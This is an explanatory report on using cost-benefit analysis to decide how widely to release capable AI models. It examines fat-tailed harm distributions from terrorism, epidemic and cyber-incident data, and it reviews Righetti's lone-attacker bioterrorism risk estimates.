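# Fat-tailed catastrophic misuse and the limits of cost-benefit analysis for AI release decisions

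## What does it mean to weigh AI access benefits against expected misuse costs?

In a cost-benefit analysis, an analyst expresses every gain and loss in one unit, usually money, and picks the option whose expected benefits exceed its expected costs by the most. Governments have long used this method for roads, medicines and pollution limits. More recently, researchers have applied it to how widely a developer should share a capable AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks for users.

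Releasing a model more widely gives very many people a small gain each, in time saved or in work they could not have done alone. These gains are the access benefits. Wider release also puts the model within reach of a few people who want to break into computer networks or make a pathogen. The misuse cost is the harm that people deliberately cause with the model's help, beyond what would have happened without it. Weighing the two relies on the average harm, which becomes unstable and may not exist if a single event can do more harm than all earlier events together.

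### The release rule

Executive Order 12866 has required US federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of major regulations since 1993, as Robinson, a researcher at Harvard's school of public health, recounts. It tells agencies to "select those approaches that maximize net benefits", wording that the White House budget office repeated in its revised guidance for analysts (OMB, 2023). The order does not bind AI developers, but the same reasoning applies to releasing a model, and at least one developer has endorsed it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, advises developers to weigh the added risk of an open release against its added benefit.

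Marginal analysis, which judges a decision by the small change it makes while everything else stays fixed, turns this advice into a test for each step. Suppose that a developer already offers a model to some users and considers admitting more. Whatever would happen anyway drops out of the comparison. What remains is the extra access benefit, ΔB, and the extra expected misuse cost, ΔE(C). The standard release rule is to take the step when

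ΔB > ΔE(C)

and otherwise to leave access as it is. A first release is the same test with "no access" as the starting point. On the cost side, only the harm that the release adds to what older models and other tools already allow should count; the usual name for this is marginal risk, and it brings difficulties of its own when releases follow one another.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) the expected harm from each route to an attack is a product:

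expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × average harm of a success

For each route to misuse, the expected harm is the number of attempts times their chance of success times the average harm of a success. The expected harm that an AI model adds is the sum of these products with the model available, minus the sum without it. Better security can lower the number of attempts and their chance of success. The average harm of a success is harder to estimate because it covers attacks of every size, including sizes that nobody has yet seen. The formula also assumes that this average is finite.

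Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, sets up the same comparison over time. The welfare that a release policy produces is

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) (b(t) − H(t)) dt − I

Here b is the flow of access benefits, H is the flow of expected harm, and ρ is the discount rate, which makes later years count for less. I is a one-time loss, mainly to account for the fact that nobody can recall a published model. The best policy is the one with the largest W. Commey states that the social cost of a catastrophe is a given input to this model. The model can rank policies once somebody supplies that number, but it doesn't provide a way to estimate it.

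### Diffuse gains, concentrated harm

Economists can measure a good part of the access benefits fairly directly. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) used online choice experiments with representative samples of US adults to estimate how much money people would need to give up AI chatbots for one month. In March 2026 the mean was $124.50 and the median $11.40. These amounts reflect only the value above the price, because someone who gives up a tool also stops paying for it (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *What is generative AI worth?*, companion web page). With 115 million adult users, the paper's total comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in the July 2025 survey.

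That sum covers all the chatbots together, so any single new model accounts for only part of it. The gains are also uneven. On these figures, the half of users who value the tools least account for less than 5% of the total. The total is still fairly predictable, because it adds up millions of separate valuations and a new survey can correct last year's estimate. It rose by about half between the two surveys, which is a large change for an economic statistic but small compared with the uncertainty about misuse.

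User surveys miss some benefits. Tse and colleagues list several that come from open models in particular: outside researchers can audit them, defenders can run them on their own systems, and developers can adapt them to languages that large companies neglect. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) report that few studies measure the economic effect of open models. They infer a possible value from related fields, such as a European Commission estimate that open science brings the EU €65–95 billion a year.

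Unlike the benefits of access, the costs of the worst kinds of misuse are zero in most years, and in a bad year one event could cause nearly all the harm. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) puts the yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic at 0.15% without advanced AI help. The estimate is 1.0% if AI systems come to teach laboratory skills and help plan attacks, and nobody adds new safeguards. The central estimate is that an epidemic that took off would kill 2.5 million people. The 90% range for expected deaths per year in the AI case is 1,200 to 305,000, a factor of about 250.

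The benefits and the misuse costs also fall on different people. Users choose to use a model and receive most of the benefit themselves, while the victims of an epidemic caused with its help may never have heard of it. Cost-benefit analysis in its plain form adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are, and so does the standard release rule.

### From restricted access to open weights

A developer can choose how much access to give to a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, sets out seven levels. At the first, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the second, people can use it only through an application such as a chatbot. At the third, other companies' software can send it requests. At the fourth, customers can also fine-tune the model, which means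 adjusting it with their own data, while it stays on the developer's computers. At the fifth, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The last two levels also include the training data and code, one with licence restrictions and one without.

Under restricted access, the developer keeps the model and decides who may use which capabilities. It can monitor for abuse, close accounts and correct faults for everyone at once. Releasing the weights permanently removes these controls, and Bengio and colleagues report that the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests are much easier to remove from an open model. The same freedom to modify the model produces many of the benefits of open release. Organisations with sensitive data can run the model on their own machines,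 and researchers who cannot afford to train one can study it.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes accounting for these differences on the cost side of the rule, with one multiplier for each type of access. The multiplier is 1 for public API access, below 1 for gated access, and can exceed 1 for open weights. Applying the same multiplier to all misuse is convenient but crude, because removing a safeguard matters much more to a novice than to an organisation that could build or steal a similar model. Commey's model treats these groups separately. Determined attackers can remove the safeguards from an open model or find a substitute for a closed one, but the safeguards still deter casual misuse.

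Developers can also widen access in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI had vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 first, then broadened access, and released the weights last. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a game between a defender and an attacker to test this kind of head start. Giving defenders the new model early was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulated cases, depending on which model the developer was releasing. The figure was highest for the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its Claude Mythos Preview, where offensive ability increased the most.

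How far along this range a developer should go depends heavily on the misuse cost. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost none. Each policy was best in some combinations. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse, and in 38.2% of those in the highest quarter. These percentages are not probabilities, and Commey found that they change a great deal when the analyst widens or narrows the ranges. The comparison still shows that an error in estimating the misuse cost can change the decision.

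### Expected value, fat tails and the tail index

The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 is an expected loss of $10. Over many repetitions, the average loss approaches $10, which is the main reason to take expected values seriously. The number of repetitions needed depends on how large the rare outcomes can be.

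A distribution has a fat tail if the chance of an extreme outcome falls slowly, as a power of its size, and not exponentially. For large values of x,

P(harm greater than x) is proportional to x^(−α)

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. Events ten times as large are a hundred times as rare when α = 2, but only ten times as rare when α = 1. At α = 1, tolls between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths therefore add as much to expected harm as tolls between 1,000 and 10,000, and so does each tenfold range above that. The mean is infinite when α is 1 or below, unless something caps the harm.

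Two invented distributions of death tolls, each with a mean of 3,000 deaths per attack, illustrate the difference. One is exponential, a standard thin-tailed form, and the other is a power law that starts at 1,000 deaths and has α = 1.5.

| Chance that one attack kills more than | Exponential | Power law, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people | 1 in 28 | 1 in 32 |
| 100,000 people | 1 in 300 trillion | 1 in 1,000 |
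| 1,000,000 people | practically zero | 1 in 32,000 |

The columns almost agree at 10,000 deaths but diverge at tolls that a short historical record is unlikely to contain, so the average of past losses is a poor guide to expected harm. A fatter power law, with α = 1.1 and the same starting point of 1,000 deaths, has a mean of 11,000. Only about one attack in 160 kills more than 100,000 people, yet those attacks account for 63% of the expected harm. A record of twenty attacks has an 88% chance of containing none of them, and the average toll in a record without any would be around 4,100, well under half the true mean. When an attack of that size did come, it would typically kill more people than the previous twenty combined.

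A record without disasters is even less informative. Özcan and colleagues note that widespread catastrophic misuse of open models had not occurred by 2025, and they warn against taking this as evidence of safety. If the chance of a mass-casualty attack is 0.1% a year, the probability of ten years without one is about 99%. If the chance is 1% a year, that probability is still about 90%. A decade without an attack therefore does little to show which of these risks is the true one, even though one is ten times the other.

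The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that experience alone cannot supply accurate enough probabilities for extreme disasters, since these lie outside its usual range. An analyst can cut off a thin tail at some point and still approximate what matters well, but Weitzman warned that there is no general assurance of this for fat tails. At the extreme, as the economist William Nordhaus observes, fat tails combined with unlimited exposure make the expected loss infinite, a possibility that Weitzman's dismal theorem develops.

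Some authors, including Weitzman, call any tail fat if it thins out more slowly than an exponential one. That definition includes the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome follows a bell curve. A lognormal can produce very large outcomes, but its mean is always finite and no single α describes its tail. Here "fat tail" refers only to power laws, so evidence that harms follow a lognormal counts as evidence against a fat tail.

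### A worked release decision

The following sections use the same example, with hypothetical numbers. A developer is considering a release that would bring $20 billion a year in access benefits but add 0.1 percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Each death counts as a loss of $10 million.

These figures are all plausible. The benefit is about 12% of the $172 billion that US users already draw from chatbots. The added chance of attack is smaller than the 0.85-percentage-point increase that Righetti estimated for epidemics alone without new safeguards. The $10 million is a value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death divided by the size of that reduction. If people will each pay $1,000 to lower their risk by one in 10,000, the value is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's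 *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025 and $9.9 million for 2016. Righetti's conversion of 12,000 expected deaths into roughly $100 billion implies a little over $8 million.

Suppose first that every such attack kills exactly 3,000 people. At $10 million per death, the loss from one attack is $30 billion. Multiplying this by the added annual chance of 0.001 gives an expected misuse cost of $30 million a year. The access benefits are more than 600 times as large, so the release easily passes the cost-benefit test. It still passes with the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death, which raises the expected cost to about $43 million a year.

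In any given year, the added attack either happens and costs $30 billion or does not happen, but the rule treats that gamble as equal to a certain loss of $30 million a year. The verdict also depends on using a fixed death toll. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected cost would equal the benefits if an attack killed 2 million people, which is less than Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic that takes off. Later sections change one assumption at a time.

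## Are the harms of terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks fat-tailed?

The worked example assumes that every attack kills 3,000 people. Real attacks, epidemics and cyber incidents differ in size by factors of thousands, so the expected harm depends heavily on whether the tail index α is above 1, which makes the mean finite. Estimates of α for deaths in terrorist attacks, deaths in epidemics and losses from cyber incidents fall on both sides of 1.

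### How researchers estimate a tail index

A power law usually describes only the larger events in a record. The researcher therefore picks a cut-off, x_min, and leaves out everything below it. The standard estimate is then

α = n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

where n is the number of events above the cut-off and the x_i are their sizes. If α is 1.4, events above the cut-off are typically about twice its size, and if α is 0.6 they are typically about five times its size. The standard error is roughly α divided by the square root of n. With only 25 events above the cut-off, an estimate of 1.0 has a standard error of 0.2, so the data could easily come from a distribution with a finite mean or from one without.

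Many papers give the exponent of the density, which is α + 1, and others give ξ, which is 1/α. The figures below are all converted to α.

A cut-off that is too low includes ordinary events that follow some other pattern, while one that is too high throws away data. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) uses the common solution of choosing the cut-off that makes the gap between the observed and fitted curves smallest. It also shows why the older shortcut of drawing a straight line through a plot of size against rank is unreliable. In one of its trade samples, the line has a slope of 1.39, but the proper fit gives an α of 1.9.

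Researchers then test the fit by generating many artificial records from the fitted power law. The p-value is the share of these that lie further from a power law than the real record does, so a very small p-value counts against the power law. Authors sometimes mistake a small p-value for support. For example, *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), a study of thefts from cryptocurrency systems, reports a p-value below 0.001 and treats the power law as confirmed.

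Even a good fit does not rule out other curves. The lognormal, whose mean is always finite, bends downwards on a logarithmic plot, but the bend can be too slight to see over a limited range. With few extreme events, a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under each curve, often cannot distinguish them.

### Terrorism

*Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism* (Clauset and Young) gave the first estimate, from a database of attacks between 1968 and 2004. Its α was close to 1, the boundary for a finite mean. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) then estimated α at 1.38 for deaths per attack, with a standard error of 0.06. Its data covered 9,101 deadly attacks, 547 of them above the cut-off of 12 deaths. It also rejected the lognormal.

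*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) extended the data to 13,274 deadly attacks and compared the curves only above a cut-off of 10 deaths. It again found an α of about 1.4, but the lognormal and another thinner-tailed curve, the stretched exponential, fitted about as well as the power law, so the earlier rejection no longer held.

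With the attack on New York of 11 September 2001 (2,749 deaths) removed from the data, the power law gave a 30% probability of at least one attack of that size between 1968 and 2007, or 35% when the cut-off could also vary. The stretched exponential gave 19% and the lognormal 11%. All of these probabilities are high enough that the attack was not a freak event, but they differ by a factor of about three. The estimates would differ far more for an attack that killed a million people, and there are no data on attacks of that size to show which curve is right.

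The estimate of α also depended on the cut-off. When Clauset and Woodard resampled the data and re-estimated the cut-off each time, it was 4 or 5 deaths in 15% of cases, and the average α in those cases was 1.21. International attacks, in which the attackers and the target come from different countries, had a much fatter tail, with an α of 0.93 (standard error 0.04). They make up 12% of the database, so the worldwide figure averages over groups of attacks with quite different tails. According to *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009), the power law holds when researchers separate attacks by weapon or by the wealth of the target country, but not by region or tactic.

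The same paper offers a possible explanation for the power law. In its model, terrorist cells merge and break up over time, and larger cells carry out deadlier attacks. The model predicts an α of 1.5, close to the estimate for all attacks.

### Epidemics

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The average toll is 4.9 million and the median is 76,000. The Black Death accounts for about 39% of all the deaths. For the 25 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, Cirillo and Taleb estimated a tail exponent α of about 0.62, with a range of 0.47 to 0.91 within one standard error. An α of 1 or less implies an infinite mean, though they concede in a footnote that more data could make the mean finite. They also point out that world population caps any death toll, so the infinite mean is a property of the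 fitted curve and not of actual epidemics.

Old death tolls are often guesses, so Cirillo and Taleb changed every toll at random by up to 20%, and separately dropped up to seven epidemics from the list, 10,000 times in each case. Their estimate of α consistently stayed below 1. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few bad numbers, but a power law may still be the wrong curve.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, argued that the data cannot settle whether epidemic deaths follow a power law. A lognormal fitted all 72 epidemics well. The power law fitted comparably well only for the 21 largest, those with more than 350,000 deaths, and when smaller epidemics were included the lognormal fitted significantly better. The estimate of α also kept rising with the cut-off, starting from 0.34 at 33,000 deaths, whereas for a true power law it should stabilise.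 Finally, Corral drew 72 artificial epidemics from the fitted lognormal and found the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean.

Corral's objection is strong, but it gives planners little reassurance. The standard formula gives the fitted lognormal a mean of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, five times the average in the historical list. An analyst who used the historical average would badly underestimate the expected harm under either curve.

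Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a larger and more recent record of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, with known durations and death counts for 182 of them. They measured intensity, which is deaths divided by world population and by the length of the epidemic in years, partly because it has no fixed upper limit. The tail had an α of about 0.71, which stayed nearly the same over a wide range of cut-offs. That stability addresses one of Corral's objections, but for intensity rather than total deaths. A slow epidemic such as HIV/AIDS can kill tens of millions at a modest intensity, so an α of 0.71 for intensity doesn't confirm 0.62 for total deaths.

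Marani and colleagues also found that the shape of the distribution stayed constant over the centuries while the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. At the recent rate, they expect an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza about once in 400 years. In a conference abstract, they extended the same approach to much larger epidemics and estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would occur on average at least once in 12,000 years. No epidemic in the data came near that size, so the estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the power law continues to hold at that scale.

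There is a good theoretical reason to expect something like a power law for contagious disease. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, observes that the growth rate of an epidemic can have a thin tail while the death toll has a fat one. Suppose that deaths grow as e^(rt), where r is the growth rate and t the time the disease spreads unchecked, and that r follows an exponential distribution with P(r > s) = e^(−ks). Then

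P(deaths > x) = P(r > ln x / t) = x^(−k/t)

which is a power law with α = k/t. The longer the disease spreads unchecked, the smaller α becomes. The argument should apply to anything that copies itself, including a computer worm, as long as nothing stops the growth.

### Cyber incidents

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports tail index estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, from studies published in 2019 and 2020. A tail index below 1 implies an infinite mean. For the operational losses of banks, such as fraud and system failures, the paper reports values of 0.7 to 1.2. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) also gives 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, with the caveat that nobody can be sure an infinite-mean distribution produced any real dataset, since every finite dataset has a finite average.

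The newest estimate comes from *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to group insurance claims filed between 2020 and 2024 by the event that caused them. It found more than 150 events with at least two victims. The paper measured an event's size by the number of organisations that filed a claim, because deductibles and policy limits make payouts a poor measure. A power law with an α between 0.70 and 0.85 was statistically plausible, which means that each tenfold increase in size made an event five to seven times rarer.

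From this they estimate that an event 100 times as large as the biggest one in their data would occur about every 206 years and cost $100–250 billion, a loss they regard as manageable by the standards of other kinds of insurance. This may be right for an insurer that limits its payouts, but it covers events of only one size, and an expected loss includes events of every size. Their 206-year estimate implies that events become about 6.4 times rarer for each tenfold increase in size. Each tenfold range therefore adds about 1.6 times as much to the expected loss as the range below it, so the total grows without limit unless losses are capped.

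These data are limited evidence about misuse for two reasons. A tail index estimated from victim counts applies to financial losses only if losses rise in proportion to victims, and Henderson and colleagues expect events with the same number of victims to differ tenfold in cost. The events also include accidents, and one of the largest was the CrowdStrike outage, caused by a faulty software update.

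### From past records to AI misuse

None of these records covers AI misuse. Most of the terrorist attacks involved explosives or firearms, and nearly all of the epidemics were natural. Clauset and Woodard note that chemical and biological attacks of every size have been rare, so there is hardly any historical data for estimating the tail of the deliberate epidemics that Righetti models. Marani and colleagues also excluded epidemics after 1945 because they wanted ones that vaccines and modern treatment had not stopped.

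An old index could still be useful if AI changed only how often attacks happen. The expected number of attacks per year that kill more than x people is

N × P(one attack kills more than x)

where N is the number of attacks per year. If AI raises N and leaves the second factor alone, the number of large attacks rises in proportion and α stays the same. Clauset and Woodard's forecast for 2012–2021 works in this way. With about 400 deadly attacks a year, their power law gave a 12% chance of at least one attack on the scale of 11 September within the decade. With 2,000 a year the chance was 46%, and with 10,000 it was 94%.

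Changes in severity are harder to handle. If AI made every attack twice as deadly, α would again stay the same, but with an α of 1.4, attacks above any large size would become about 2.6 times as frequent. If AI instead helped most with the largest attacks, for example by giving one person skills that used to require a large organisation, α would fall. In the model of merging and splitting cells, severity depends on the size of the group, and a tool that replaced group members would break that link. AI could also mostly add minor attacks by novices, which would make a fitted tail look thinner even though the danger from the largest attacks had not changed.

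Surnow's *Who Pays?* reports that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. This could mean more attacks and more victims per flaw, since fewer organisations will have repaired their systems in time. Surnow expects attackers to turn to small and foreign firms that lack access to the best defensive models. Attackers who change targets in response to defences violate the assumption, shared by all the estimates above, that future events come from the same distribution as past ones. Clauset and Woodard say this assumption is unlikely to hold in the long term, and that their probabilities already include the effect of past prevention.

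### Two arguments that AI losses will be fat-tailed

Insurers have begun to ask what losses to expect from AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. It also reports that the worst incidents became more serious. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search results that had allegedly cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and families had begun to file wrongful-death suits.

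Trout and colleagues conclude that the losses "could become heavy-tailed" if nobody works to control the largest ones. They add that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could harm thousands of policyholders at once. Fat tails would undermine insurance by making pooling ineffective. For independent losses with an α of 0.7, an insurer that takes on ten times as many policies collects ten times the premiums, but its typical total loss grows about 27-fold.

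This forecast is based on reasoning, without a fitted tail distribution. The evidence for rising severity comes from a handful of cases, and Trout and colleagues call their incident data too noisy for strong conclusions. Most of the cases are errors and accidents, and they expect insurers always to struggle to price criminal misuse. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, which gives the company a commercial interest in the market the report proposes to build.

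Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, starts from theory. The model has a single control parameter, c, which might stand for computing power, autonomy or the intensity of attacks on the system. As long as c stays below a critical value c*, the system is safe and the loss Y is zero. Above c* the system jumps to a different state, and the loss grows with the distance past the threshold:

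Y ∝ (c − c*)^q

where q is a positive constant. For a loss to exceed y, c must then pass the threshold by an amount proportional to y^(1/q). If c has a power-law tail with index a, the loss has one with α = a/q. If c has an exponential tail, the loss has no power-law tail at all, whatever the value of q. In this version of the model, the fat tail in the losses comes entirely from the fat tail assumed for c.

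Perrier's theorem also allows for losses that become infinite as c approaches the threshold c* from above. The largest losses then occur when c is just above c*, and losses follow a power law with α = 1/q even if c itself has a thin tail. This result requires the loss at the threshold to be unlimited. The paper does not distinguish between the two versions. Its theorem assumes that the margin past the threshold shrinks towards zero as losses increase, but in its main formula the margin grows.

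Perrier uses no data and does not specify what c would measure in a real AI system. In the model, AI losses would be fat-tailed under certain conditions, but whether those conditions hold is unknown.

### The worked decision with a borrowed tail

If death tolls above the worked example's minimum of 1,000 follow a power law with tail exponent α above 1, the average toll is 1,000 × α/(α − 1). The table replaces the example's fixed toll with tails from the terrorism and epidemic records and leaves its other numbers unchanged.

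| Where α comes from | α | Median toll | Average toll | Expected misuse cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terrorist attacks (Clauset and colleagues) | 1.38 | 1,650 | 3,630 | $36 million |
| All terrorist attacks, low cut-off (Clauset and Woodard) | 1.21 | 1,770 | 5,760 | $58 million |
| International terrorist attacks (Clauset and Woodard) | 0.93 | 2,110 | infinite | infinite |
| Epidemic deaths (Cirillo and Taleb) | 0.62 | 3,060 | infinite | infinite |

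In the first two rows, the access benefits of $20 billion a year are still hundreds of times larger than the misuse cost, so the release passes. The cost reaches $20 billion only when α falls to about 1.0005. The release therefore clearly passes with almost any finite mean, but if α is 1 or below, the expected cost is infinite and the release fails however large its benefits are.

The median tolls in the terrorism rows are close together, so the first few attacks would do little to show which row was right. Existing data also help little at this size, because the terrorism database contains only one attack with more than 1,000 deaths. The table's assumptions about larger attacks are all extrapolated, mostly from attacks that killed dozens of people. The estimate for international attacks, which changes the answer from yes to no, is less than two standard errors below 1.

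## How large are the expected misuse costs of releasing a capable AI model?

Analysts can learn from historical records how harms vary in size, but not how often people would attack with an AI model's help. To estimate an expected misuse cost, they have to combine judgements about who might attack, how many would succeed and how much harm would follow. Researchers have done this for biological attacks and, more recently, cyberattacks.

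### A model of lone attackers

Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit organisation GovAI, modelled one narrow route to harm. A person or a group of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. An epidemic here means more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. The model multiplies six parameters:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

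- A is the number of people with the education and the money, roughly $10,000 to $100,000, to make an attempt.
- L is the share of them who could build a known virus in a working laboratory.
- O is the share of those who would also succeed outside ideal conditions, which means obtaining materials, avoiding the police and releasing the virus.
- R is the share who would try in a given year.
- E is the chance that a released virus starts an epidemic.
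- D is the average death toll of an epidemic that takes off.

The first four parameters differ between three groups of people. Where a cell below has two values, the second applies if AI systems start teaching laboratory skills and helping to plan attacks, and nobody adds new safeguards.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
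| A: number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could build a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: would also succeed in practice | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| R: would try, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

E is about 20% and D about 2.5 million deaths, both with and without advanced AI. Multiplying the rounded values gives a yearly chance of an epidemic of about 0.16% without advanced AI and 1.1% with it. Righetti's simulations give 0.15% and 1.05%.

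In the table, PhDs account for about three quarters of the risk without advanced AI, even though they are by far the smallest group. With advanced AI, science and engineering graduates account for about 60%. Greater laboratory skill alone would raise the yearly chance to about 0.7%. The rest of the increase comes from doubling R, because Righetti assumes that more people would try if they expected to succeed. No data support a doubling in particular.

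O stays the same even though the scenario includes help with planning. Righetti reasons that people who succeed in the laboratory only because of AI would be less able than those who succeed without it, and assumes this cancels the benefit of better plans.

University statistics support A fairly well, but the evidence for L and R is weaker. Righetti found no public experiment on how well novices perform in a laboratory, so the estimate of L relied on a survey of experts and on analogies such as error rates in surgery. For R, Righetti used comparisons with other rare kinds of violence. Known attempts to assassinate US presidents suggest about 0.1 attempts per million people a year, and known cases of terrorists pursuing biological agents suggest about 0.01. Righetti chose 0.03 for the graduates, with a 90% range from 0.003 to 0.3. Public records may miss many attempts. They include about one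 ricin case every three years in the United States, while some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

For E, Righetti relied heavily on private conversations with experts. The survey was little help, because both the experts and the forecasters split into two camps over whether any known virus design could cause an epidemic.

### The reviewers' estimates

Six subject-matter experts and five "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed a draft and then gave their own estimates. The table shows the medians, with 90% ranges in brackets.

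| Estimate | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti, no advanced AI | 0.15% | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) |
| Righetti, AI teaches and plans | 1.0% | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| All reviewers, no advanced AI | 0.1% | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
| All reviewers, AI teaches and plans | 0.6% | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |
| Six experts, no advanced AI | 0.2% | 5,000 (58 to 237,000) |
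| Six experts, AI teaches and plans | 0.6% | 7,000 (500 to 550,000) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and numbers before giving their own. A separate survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who had not seen Righetti's estimates, gave somewhat higher figures. They put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at about 0.3% a year, rising to about 2% in a similar AI scenario. That question also covered laboratory accidents, which may explain part of the gap.

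The reviewers disagreed widely, and some of their 90% ranges did not overlap. Their uncertainty also grew with each step of the calculation. The median reviewer's range covered about a factor of ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

The difference between the two cases matters most for the release rule. Righetti's medians rise by 12,000 deaths a year and those of the six experts rise by 2,000, but the top of the experts' range rises from 237,000 to 550,000.

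Righetti gives somewhat different figures in GovAI's web summary. There, the annual probability rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, which is equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion. These probabilities match the reviewers' medians in the full report, which values each death at $8.75 million to reach its own figure of about $100 billion. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either version.

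The value assigned to each death matters more. Righetti used US government guidance but considered alternatives for a worldwide analysis, where average incomes are lower. The cost falls to $36 billion at $3 million per death and to about $16 billion at $1.3 million, the lowest value considered.

### How much depends on the upper end

Expected deaths have a range because nobody knows the true parameter values. Righetti drew 100,000 random combinations of plausible values and calculated the expected deaths for each. The 14,000 figure is the median of these results, according to a chart in the report's summary. Multiplying the central values, a 1.05% chance of an epidemic and an average of 2.5 million deaths, gives a higher figure of about 26,000 deaths a year.

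The release rule requires the mean rather than the median, which doesn't reflect how bad the worst cases are. The median could still be 14,000 deaths a year if the top of the range were 3 million instead of 305,000.

The published range allows a rough estimate of the mean. A lognormal distribution with a median of 14,000 deaths a year and the same ratio between the ends of its 90% range as the published range has a mean of about 58,000. The worst 5% of parameter combinations account for about half of that mean. The same calculation for the case without advanced AI gives a mean of about 8,000. At $8.75 million per death, the increase of about 50,000 deaths a year costs more than $400 billion, about four times the published figure. The lognormal is only an approximation, but Righetti used lognormals for most of the parameters.

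The severity of epidemics has a similar effect. Righetti compared several sources on epidemic size, and most implied an average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics with more than 100 million deaths lowered the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million, so a few very large epidemics account for more than half of the expected harm. The surveyed experts thought people were much less likely to cause epidemics of that size than the historical record implies, perhaps because such a virus would be harder to design.

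Righetti ultimately uses a lognormal for D, although the report describes epidemic sizes as following a power law that falls faster above about 1 million deaths. An uncapped power law with an α below 1, like those fitted to past epidemics, would make the expected cost infinite, so Righetti's figure is finite partly because of the assumed tail.

Another scenario adds AI help in discovering new viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but the average death toll rises from 2.5 million to 10 million. The median of expected deaths goes up from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, almost entirely because the epidemics are larger.

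All these figures describe AI systems without new safeguards, so they apply most directly to open-weight models. They also leave out better-resourced groups and non-contagious agents such as anthrax, and Righetti suggests reading them as a lower bound on total biological risk.

A simpler calculation for open weights starts from a pandemic like COVID-19. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, and the alternative is a closed model whose safeguards prevent this. If publication adds a third of a percentage point to the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people, expected deaths rise by 100,000 a year. At $1 million to $10 million per death, the cost is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. This estimate depends on the model having this capability and on the added probability, which nobody has measured.

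### Does AI help novices this much?

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published evidence and concluded that it did not support the popular concern about AI and biological weapons. The review found four studies of whether language models help people plan an attack. The earliest, with 9 to 12 students, reported that models could help but had no comparison group using only the internet. Studies by the research organisation RAND, with 45 people, and OpenAI, with 100, included such a group, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not fully describe its methods.

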